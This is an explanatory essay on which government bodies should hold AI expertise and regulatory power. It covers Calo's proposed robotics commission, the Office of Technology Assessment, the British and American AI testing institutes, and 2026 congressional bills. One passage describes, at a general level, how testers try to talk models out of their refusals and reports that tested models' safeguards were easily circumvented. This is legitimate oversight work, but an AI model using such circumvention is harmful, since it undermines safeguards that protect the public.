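# Which government institutions should hold AI expertise and regulatory authority

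## Calo's question and his Federal Robotics Commission

Artificial intelligence (AI) is used in fields that separate government bodies oversee, such as medicines, aviation, road safety, finance and consumer protection. A government that wants to oversee AI has to decide which of those bodies should do the work, or whether to create a new one, and it has to find people who understand the technology. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, addressed the two problems together in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), an essay for the *UC Davis Law Review*. He could find no hearing on AI in either house of Congress before 2016, and earlier calls for a Federal Automation Commission had led to nothing. In 2014 he had outlined a Federal Robotics Commission, a small body that would advise the rest of government and would not regulate anyone at first.

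### Expertise and authority

A government can give an institution technical expertise, regulatory authority, or both. Technical expertise means the staff, tools and access that let a public body judge claims about AI systems for itself. Regulatory authority means the legal power to make binding rules, demand information, grant or refuse approval, or punish. For example, a government laboratory may employ excellent engineers but have no power to stop a product, while a consumer protection agency may have the power to sue a company but no staff who can read its code.

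In the United States, an institution's place in government also determines who can dismiss its leaders. An ordinary executive agency has a single head, whom the president can remove for any reason. An independent commission has several members who serve staggered terms, and Congress has by statute let the president remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer protection and competition, was the leading example. A congressional office studies issues for the legislature and advises it, but has no power over companies. The Congressional Research Service is one such office, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was another until Congress closed it in 1995.

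The independent commission lost much of its legal basis on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that courts at first read as protecting multimember boards in general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes rules with the force of law, investigates businesses and files lawsuits, so the president must be able to control the people who do this work. According to the law firm Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026), the ruling affects dozens of agencies with similar removal protections, though the Court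 left room for exceptions and named the Federal Reserve as a possible one. Congress can presumably still give an AI regulator several members and staggered terms, but it probably cannot protect those members from dismissal if they make rules or bring cases. It is less clear how far the ruling applies to a body that only advises.

### What Calo asked in 2017

Calo described American AI policy as piecemeal, with federal agencies, states and cities each dealing separately with the parts of AI that touched their own work. He saw some merit in this because rules can fit their context and governments can try different approaches, which is the usual argument for leaving matters to the states. He also noted that some people wanted the opposite, such as a kind of Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for algorithms.

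Calo thought the common complaint that law is too slow to keep up with technology was misguided. Some statutes do become outdated, such as the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which rests on assumptions about electronic messages that no longer held once the internet arrived. But Calo regarded such failures as avoidable and often political, and he offered the FTC as a counterexample. Its statute forbids unfair and deceptive practices without naming any technology, so the agency could keep applying the same standard as products changed.

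Calo thought the better-grounded complaint was that government lacks expertise. Public bodies hire slowly and compete with industry for the same people. He counted as few as seven companies, including Google, Facebook and China's Baidu, that seemed to have AI capabilities far beyond those of any other institution. Officials without their own experts must either rely on companies that have a stake in the decision or delay deciding, and Calo thought the resulting paralysis also hurt innovation.

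Calo listed several remedies without choosing among them. The government could set up a federal advisory committee on AI inside an existing department, or create a standalone Federal Robotics Commission. It could revive the Office of Technology Assessment, build up the Congressional Research Service, or enlarge the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Or each branch of government could hire its own technical staff at every level. He had in mind expertise ranging from the ability to test a company's claims in a laboratory to a working understanding of AI among legislators and judges.

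These are all ways to acquire expertise, and none would by itself give anyone new power over companies. Calo still saw a role for binding rules. Elsewhere in the essay, he warned that the few firms dominating AI would prefer ethical standards to law because they could ignore the standards without penalty. He left open whether the experts and the enforcers should belong to the same institution.

### The Toyota case and the 2014 proposal

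The robotics commission on that list came from *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), which Calo wrote for the Brookings Institution. He began with the investigation of Toyota vehicles that customers alleged had accelerated unexpectedly, causing deaths and injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found a mechanical fault in which floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. Other experts suspected the software, and Congress directed the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. NHTSA had nobody who could work out how the car's software and hardware interacted, so it turned to NASA engineers, whose February 2011 report cleared Toyota's electronics.

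Calo argued that the government cannot do this routinely, because NASA's engineers have other work and driverless cars would run software far more complex than anything in a 2010 sedan. The case can also be read less favorably to him, since the expertise already existed inside the federal government, and an agency with authority but no software specialists got its answer by asking for help. The agency lacked a standing arrangement for getting that help. A new commission would provide one, but an agreement between agencies to lend each other staff might too.

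His other examples came from aviation and finance. Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to plan for drones in the national airspace by 2015. FAA officials at first avoided the privacy question, saying the agency's expertise was in safety, and took it up formally only under heavy outside pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets, had studied high-speed trading algorithms for years. It seemed to Calo no closer to a solution than just after the "flash crash" of 2010, when the market lost a significant part of its value within minutes. He also imagined a learning program that combines harmless-looking data into what amounts to inside information. SEC rules require a trader to be aware of using such information, so prosecutors might have no case against anyone.

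Regulators were not always too slow. Some critics thought the FDA had approved robotic surgery too quickly, by treating it as a variant of laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery. Nevada passed the first driverless car law in 2011 with a definition so broad that it covered ordinary cars with crash avoidance, and the state had to repeal the law and start again. Calo later told Hendrix, in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (2025), that legislators had based the law entirely on Google's car after Google came to them with it. This is the clearest example of the danger he described in 2017, that a government will rely on a company's account because it has no other. Some of the other examples are weaker evidence of a shortage of engineers. The FAA was reluctant to address privacy because of how it understood its job, and the gap in insider trading law comes from the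 wording of the rule.

Calo wanted a single body because he thought robots raise related problems wherever they appear. They can injure people. They sometimes behave in useful ways that their operators could not foresee, but much of criminal and tort law assigns blame based on intent and foreseeability. People also respond to robots as if they were social beings. An agency that deals only with cars or only with drones may never share what it learns about these problems with other agencies.

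The commission would start with a handful of engineers and specialists in computer science and human-computer interaction, working beside experts in law and policy. Calo hoped that decent pay and the glamour of robotics would draw people who would otherwise stay in industry or universities. He gave it six tasks:

- channel federal money into basic robotics research;
- attract skilled technologists who might otherwise be reluctant to work for the government;
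- advise other federal agencies, for example the Department of Transportation on driverless cars, the SEC on trading algorithms, the FDA on robotic medical devices and the FAA on drones;
- advise federal, state and local lawmakers;
- convene companies, officials, academics and non-profit groups from home and abroad;
- file friend-of-the-court briefs in cases that involve complex interactions of software and hardware.

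Calo deliberately left enforcement off the list. Robotics was still a fledgling industry outside factories and the military, and he saw dangers in it but nothing that yet called for specific rules. He wrote that a full enforcement body would be "deeply inadvisable." But he meant to separate expertise from authority only at first. If robotics became as important as cars or broadcasting, the country would want the "kernel of an agency that could eventually coordinate and regulate the technology" already in place.

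### Objections to the commission

Calo conceded that existing bodies could do much of the work, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House science office and the Congressional Research Service. He also acknowledged that the White House office had for a time employed a serious roboticist, Vijay Kumar. In Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014), Frank Tobe, publisher of *The Robot Report*, complained that Calo had left out the National Robotics Initiative, two congressional caucuses and the White House's coordination work. Tobe wrote that all of these were making slow progress and that acting alone would waste an opportunity.

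Calo answered in the Brookings paper that scattered expertise would make less and less sense as robotics grew, and that a body built to set standards or to serve Congress would be poorly suited to advising everyone. This is more a prediction than an argument. He made a better case in *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo* (2018), written for the Little Hoover Commission, a California state oversight body, where he proposed a similar California Robotics Commission. He argued that understanding a technology's effects on society takes people from several disciplines, and that it would be "prohibitively expensive" for every agency to hire its own set. Good technologists are also scarce, and he expected them to find a robotics commission more interesting than a technology post in another agency. The cost argument counts against a remedy he had listed only months earlier, which was to have technical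 staff in every branch and at every level.

The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow raised a different objection. Writing in *The Guardian* about an earlier article by Calo, he said he could think of no legal principle that would apply to a robot and not be equally useful for a computer. If so, a robotics agency would have no distinct subject to be expert in. Calo replied that a robot acts on the world physically, or at least directly, and that courts already treat this as important. When a word processor crashes and destroys a document, the economic loss doctrine generally stops the user from suing the maker, but the doctrine does not apply when a glitch causes physical injury. He added that even if robots are only computers, few civilian officials understand computers of this kind, so a neutral expert body is still needed.

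The second reply is stronger than the first, but it changes the proposal. Trading algorithms, one of Calo's own examples, have no bodies, and by 2017 he was writing about AI in general, which by his own account has no agreed definition. A commission for all complex software would have no obvious boundary. Tobe had made the same objection, writing that nobody can regulate what nobody has defined. A vague remit is less of a problem for an adviser than for a regulator, because bad advice about what counts as a robot binds no one. Nevada's first driverless car law is an example of the problems a loose definition causes once it has legal force.

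*Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, accepts that Calo meant the commission only to advise, but predicts that its commissioners would seek larger budgets and more power over time. The magazine feared that the commission would do to robotics what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done to nuclear power. The comparison is a poor fit, because Congress set up the nuclear commission to license and regulate from the start. OTA is a precedent against the prediction, because it was an advisory body and Congress abolished it. Still, Calo concedes most of what *Reason* alleged in the "kernel" passage, where he expected that the commission might one day regulate and counted this in its favor. After *Slaughter*, if Congress gave the commission power to write rules and bring cases, the president could very probably dismiss its members at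 will, whatever the statute said.

### Calo's later statements

More recently, Calo has mainly called for the return of OTA. In his *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2024), for a Senate hearing on privacy and AI, he urged Congress to re-establish the office and fund NIST adequately, and wrote that hearings cannot replace a dedicated, interdisciplinary and bipartisan staff. He also wanted more expertise at the FTC, which already has authority. According to Miller's *Transcript* (2024), when Senator Jacky Rosen asked about AI-enabled scams at the same hearing, he replied that investing in the FTC and its expertise was the right decision.

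He combined the two positions again in a conversation with the legal scholar Danielle Citron in the Internet Archive's *Law and Technology*. He welcomed the FTC's hiring of technologists and the work of state attorneys general, but saw no substitute for something like OTA. He still thought the complaint that law is slow was "dramatically overstated," and cited the international treaty on outer space, which governments agreed to within years of the first satellite launch.

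Calo's view of piecemeal policy has shifted in emphasis. In 2014 he called the American approach "hopelessly piecemeal," and in 2024 he told senators that it would be unwise to leave privacy law entirely to the states. In UW News' *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book* (2026), he defended state AI laws against federal attempts to override them, describing the laws as useful experiments. In the same interview he asked for "truly top-notch expertise within government," whistleblower protection, and access to company data for independent researchers.

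Unlike the Federal Robotics Commission, a revived OTA would work for Congress. Agencies and courts would still need their own experts, which may be why Calo also supports having technologists at the FTC. Because the OTA would be part of the legislature, the president could not dismiss its officials, but it also could not grow into the regulator Calo had in mind in 2014.

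## Advisory and testing bodies without regulatory power

Calo gave his commission no powers at first because the robotics industry was young. Aviation also offers an argument for keeping experts and enforcers apart permanently. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses and their own mistakes, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead, and it removes names before passing anything on.

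An AI company may similarly hesitate to show a regulator how an unreleased model fails, because the regulator could use that evidence in a later case. Sharing it with a body that cannot punish the company is less risky, and the company gets free testing by specialists. Such a body can also advise Congress, the FDA and the SEC, because its staff have no enforcement cases to handle. Companies have little reason to sue over its non-binding findings or to lobby against the staff who wrote them.

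Pilots report safety problems to NASA candidly partly because the FAA, which can penalize them, agrees not to do so for many unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI testing body that has no regulator working with it cannot offer companies that incentive, and they can decline to take part.

The two main examples of government advisory and testing bodies without regulatory power are the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied technology for Congress for two decades, and the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023.

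### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. Members had been depending on executive agencies for technical claims about projects those agencies wanted to build. The act called for "competent, unbiased information" about the physical, economic, social and political effects of technology.

The board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had six senators and six representatives, always split equally between the two parties. The board appointed the director for a six-year term, and its chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. It could subpoena witnesses and documents, but OTA could not order a company or an agency to change anything. OTA's founding act also barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it assessed evidence that others had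 produced.

In its last years OTA had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of around $22 million. It published roughly 750 reports in all, on subjects as different as acid rain, lie detectors and missile defense.

A full assessment by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could also ask on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. If OTA's board approved the study, a small staff team recruited an advisory panel of perhaps 15 to 20 outsiders, including people from companies, universities and campaign groups with opposed interests. The panel did not have to agree, and OTA alone was responsible for the text. The team commissioned papers, held workshops and sent drafts to dozens of reviewers before the board voted on whether to release the report. The report set out options and their likely consequences without recommending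 one. The process often took 18 months to two years.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, and their leaders wanted to cut Congress's own spending first. Critics said that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was too slow for the legislative calendar and duplicated work at the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office and the National Academies. Some conservatives also thought it leaned toward the Democrats, and its skeptical reports on President Reagan's missile defense program had added to that suspicion. Defenders, including Republican representative Amo Houghton, answered that OTA paid for itself. They credited one study of the Social Security Administration's computer purchases with saving $368 million. The House voted to keep a smaller OTA with money from the Library of Congress, but the Senate did not agree, and the final budget paid only for closing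 the office, which shut in September 1995.

The complaint about speed was fair, and it would matter more for AI. A two-year study could suit slower questions such as liability, but it is of little use for judging a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that its maker will replace within months. The complaint about duplication is weaker, because none of the other bodies combined this kind of technical staff with a board drawn equally from both parties.

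That board did not save OTA. Neutrality helped the office's reputation but may have made it easier to cut, because few members of Congress needed it to win an argument and no industry or public program would visibly suffer without it.

### What Congress has used since

OTA's nearest successor is a team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO produced its first technology assessment as a pilot in 2002, and in 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team of about 50 people, which soon grew. The team has covered generative AI and the use of AI in drug development and medical diagnosis, and like OTA it sets out policy options.

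The GAO team is part of a large agency that has a legal right to see other agencies' records, and Congress would find it much harder to abolish GAO than it did OTA. But no bipartisan board of legislators oversees the team's studies. GAO also mainly checks whether existing programs work, while OTA tried to study technologies before there was a program to audit.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. That year, the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the question, recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service instead.

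Members of Congress admitted that they still lacked expertise. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, said so in Nextgov's *Congress ‘doesn’t know what the hell it’s doing’ in AI regulation* (2023). Later that year Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, began a series of nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that technology executives got extraordinary access while the press and public could not assess what they said. The Senate released no comprehensive record, and the eventual report emphasized funding and had little on safeguards.

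Hickok and Rotenberg also think the secrecy helped defeat the AI bills of that period, a failure Schumer blamed on Republicans. This is hard to show, since many bills fail after public hearings too. Their complaint about access is stronger, because senators without technical staff of their own had to learn about AI partly from the companies they might regulate, the dependence Calo had warned about. Kiowa County Press reported a 2023 suggestion to gather experts from national laboratories and universities who could advise all the agencies and committees, much like OTA.

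### The dispute over a Senate select committee

In the fall of 2026 several senators proposed a Senate select committee on AI. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported on September 29 that Senator Ben Ray Luján wanted a dedicated panel because Congress could not keep pace with the technology. Senator Ruben Gallego made a similar request in a letter to the leaders of both parties, described in his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. He wanted the committee to begin with the next Congress in January 2027 and to have members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power, and a duty to produce legislative recommendations.

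Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and the idea became part of the contest between Schumer and Senator Chris Van Hollen for majority leader. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both men proposing a select committee on AI that would work alongside the existing committees and have the power and resources to help the Senate keep up (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Senate Democrats were by then debating how to set guardrails quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026).

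Van Hollen replied with his own plan, summarized in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He wants a bipartisan joint committee that would hear from a range of experts and develop legislation, a stronger oversight role for existing committees, and a re-established OTA that operates independently of the executive branch. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the think tank Center for American Progress also supports a joint committee, as a way to get action on the dangers of AI systems that do AI research.

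Schumer's answer was to rely on the existing committees. A spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming Democratic chairs on an AI agenda for January. In 2024, he had likewise urged committee chairs to send AI legislation to the full Senate, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*.

There is a reasonable case for leaving AI to existing committees. Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) shows that AI is already part of many committees' work in both chambers. In the House, one judiciary subcommittee has AI in its name and handles copyright and patents. The chairs have staff who know these fields, and they can send bills to the floor. A new committee would need months to hire people, and if it could only recommend, the same chairs would still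 have to take up its proposals. However, the 2024 approach produced little law. Hickok and Rotenberg list bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data that all failed despite bipartisan support.

A select committee would keep AI permanently on the Senate's agenda, but it would not by itself give senators anyone able to check a company's technical claims. Without that expertise, they could make only limited use of subpoenaed documents. Van Hollen's plan addresses this by including the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

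Hickenlooper also wrote in his letter that the committee would position Democrats as "the party Americans trust to act in their best interests," an argument that could hurt any such body. OTA's board was split equally between the parties, and Congress still defunded it soon after party control changed. A committee that one party presents as its own achievement would probably be easier to close.

### Britain's institute

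The AI safety institutes run tests, which the 1972 act forbade OTA to do. Britain's began in 2023 as a task force on frontier AI with £100 million in initial funding. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of its international summit at Bletchley Park, and placed it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By that year it had a budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had worked at leading AI companies.

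The institute tests whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into computer systems, how well it can act without supervision, and whether its safeguards hold. Testers ask the model questions that specialists have already answered, set it practical tasks such as attacking a mock computer network, and try to talk it out of its refusals. They share results with the developer, which can then fix weaknesses before release. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that others can run similar tests.

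Ministers created the institute without an act of Parliament, so it had no legal right to access unreleased models and could test them only when companies agreed. The US road safety agency, by contrast, crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, as the Associated Press explained in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It can buy its test cars from a dealer. Anyone can examine an AI model once it is on sale, but testing it before release requires the developer's cooperation.

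This dependence may affect what a tester publishes. In its first results, in May 2024, the British institute reported that all five models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get around their safeguards. Because it did not name the models, a hospital or bank could not use the findings to choose one, although developers could still use them.

### The American center

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. It too relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major models before and after release. Later that year it tested one model from each company jointly with the British institute.

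In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety," and the center's new instructions emphasized national security risks, foreign AI systems and service to American companies. It was to be industry's main contact for testing and joint research, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

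The center took its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the fall of 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reported. OTA's last full budget was more than twice CAISI's, even without adjusting for inflation, and OTA did not have to pay for testing.

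The center also lost two directors in 2026. The Commerce Department hired one in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). An official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the outset, so his departure alone need not mean there was a dispute. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

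The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Congress has no testing laboratory of its own, and the reports were one of its few sources of test results that did not come from the companies. Also in August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained that the administration's standards for judging whether a frontier model threatens national security were opaque (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

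On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account in ABC News relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that the White House will change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. In September Trump had asked leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Staff who test those companies' models may now report to people with a political interest in the pact's success. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do this kind of work.

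Other people think the center could gain prominence and perhaps money. This argument is serious because the center has no powers, so its findings matter only if someone with power acts on them. A small office inside NIST with no permanent director is easy to ignore. The government may respond faster if the center's staff can take a dangerous test result straight to the White House.

The center had little formal independence even before the new arrangement. It belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss, and the administration had already changed the center's name and mission and fired a director. It did have some distance from the White House, and it published results until 2026. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the new arrangement has given the testers more influence or softened their conclusions. The halt in publishing therefore seems a more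 serious problem than the reporting line.

### The bill to put the center into law

The executive branch created the center by its own decision. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish it in statute, so that abolishing it outright would take an act of Congress. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032.

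An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient for the center's duties. He offered amendments to raise the figure to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both because the right numbers were not yet clear. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. ABC News reported that OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had also asked policymakers for more funding and support for the center. Companies seldom lobby to enlarge an agency that can fine them, so OpenAI's request is some evidence that a body without regulatory power faces less opposition.

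A statute would make the center more permanent but not necessarily more independent, because the bill would keep it within the executive branch and a president could still seek informal reports from its staff. Requiring the center to publish its test results would do more to reveal political interference.

A related Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also authorize the center. Senator Hickenlooper and three colleagues from both parties reintroduced it in February, according to his office's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation* (2026). An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 with broad industry support, but its sponsors failed to attach it to the annual defense bill, Axios reported. The House bill still needed votes in both chambers after leaving committee in June, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before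 the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

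## Existing regulators, a new AI regulator or the security agencies

A testing body can discover that a model helps people break into computer networks, but another institution needs the power to order the company to fix it. In the United States, that power could go to agencies that already regulate particular fields, to a new AI regulator, or to the national security departments. In 2026, members of Congress proposed versions of the new regulator and the national security option, while the Trump administration was telling other governments to prefer existing regulators.

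### Sectoral regulators

Supporters of leaving AI to sectoral regulators, agencies that each oversee one field, argue that the harm AI can do depends on where it is used. The harm from an error in a program that reads X-rays depends on what the doctor does next, and the FDA's reviewers understand that better than a specialist in neural networks would. The FDA has already authorized more than a thousand AI-enabled medical devices under its general powers over devices.

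The FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which Calo admired because it names no technology, applies much more broadly. In December 2023 the agency used it against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement, reached without an AI statute, barred Rite Aid from using such systems for surveillance for five years. But a standard this broad gives the agency's leaders a lot of discretion. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership but the same law, it set aside its order against the company, citing the administration's AI Action Plan.

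Alex Engler, then at Brookings, thought the existing agencies had the right knowledge but not enough power. In *A Comprehensive and Distributed Approach to AI Regulation* (2023), he proposed that Congress let them subpoena the data, models and documents they need to investigate an algorithm. Each agency could also write binding rules for the most consequential systems in its field, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules might cover accuracy, disclosure or discrimination.

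Engler's plan would need technical staff in many agencies at once, which Calo had called prohibitively expensive. The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge published a possible solution by its general counsel, Ryan Clough: a central federal authority that would recruit AI specialists, lend their expertise to sectoral regulators and look for gaps in the law. Clough's authority is close to Calo's commission, but sectoral agencies would still make most of the rules.

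Britain chose the sectoral approach in a March 2023 white paper, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*. The government asked its regulators for medicines, finance, competition, data protection and other fields to apply five non-binding principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. In 2024 ministers allocated £10 million to improve the regulators' AI skills, a tenth of what the task force on frontier AI had initially received. The Labour government that took office that July promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by early 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

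The Trump administration has promoted a similar position abroad. The news site Forkast reported that on September 1 and 2, 2026, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against new AI-specific regulators and favor existing sectoral rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem."

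The main objection is that a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector. The same model may answer medical questions, write trading software and advise a teenager, and only its developer can change how it behaves. Britain ran into this problem in January 2026, when people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images were spreading, but said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating them because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The data protection regulator opened a separate case, and the government promised to bring all chatbots under the act's rules on illegal content.

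Defenders of sectoral regulation can reply that Britain needed only to amend an existing law, and that a regulator with staff and powers was ready to apply it. This reply is reasonable for harms that people have already noticed, but less convincing for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator of medicines or banks has little reason to look for that ability, and amending a statute after someone sees the harm may be too late.

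### An FDA for algorithms

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made the best-known case for a dedicated regulator in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that lawsuits and criminal law would work poorly for programs whose behavior nobody can predict or explain. The agency he proposed would sort algorithms by how predictable they are, set standards for their design and performance, and require disclosure. It could forbid the sale of the most opaque and dangerous algorithms until their developers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective. Tutt drew on the history of the FDA, which gained much of its power after disasters, including one in 1937 in which a medicine killed more than 100 people.

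Drug approval is an imperfect template for regulating AI. A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular disease, and the drug then stays the same. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may change it every few weeks, so no trial could show that it is "effective" in the way a drug is. A regulator could still assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe and whether its safeguards are good enough. The main proposals of 2026 focus on these two narrower questions.

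### The proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would give a new agency the most power. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on September 23, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department on scientific and technical matters. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released three weeks before introducing the bill, describes a cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Companies that broke the ban could face a "corporate death penalty," and individuals up to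 20 years in prison.

The bill would also stop work on advanced AI until the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill counts a system as advanced if training it took at least 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025, so the pause would affect many developers. Most regulatory laws let companies carry on when the regulator has no staff, but this bill would make them wait, which would give them a strong reason to lobby for a well-funded department. However, Congress or the president could also make the pause last a very long time by neglecting the department.

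Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised its sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary." Representative Luz Rivas had introduced a separate bill in June, *To establish the Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which went to the House Oversight Committee.

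The FRONTIER Act would leave more of the work to private experts. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to assess their safeguards continuously.

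These verifiers would be private bodies licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, who would also write the rules. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Companies would not need approval before releasing a model. But a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing and go to court.

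Under this arrangement the government would have the authority, and most of the expertise would be in private firms that the developers choose and pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to prevent this by making verifiers demonstrate their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. The under secretary could also revoke a verifier's license if models it had passed turned out to be unsafe. To use that power well, the under secretary would need staff who can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

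The bill may not provide them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text creates the post of under secretary in one line of its definitions. The text authorizes no money and gives no special hiring powers, yet the under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules. The Secretary of Commerce would fill the post without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. A June draft had given most of these duties to the department's existing testing center, with $100 million a year and permission to pay experts above normal federal rates. Trahan's revised version of November 2026 would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. That would give the under secretary an organization, but its value would still depend on money and hiring.

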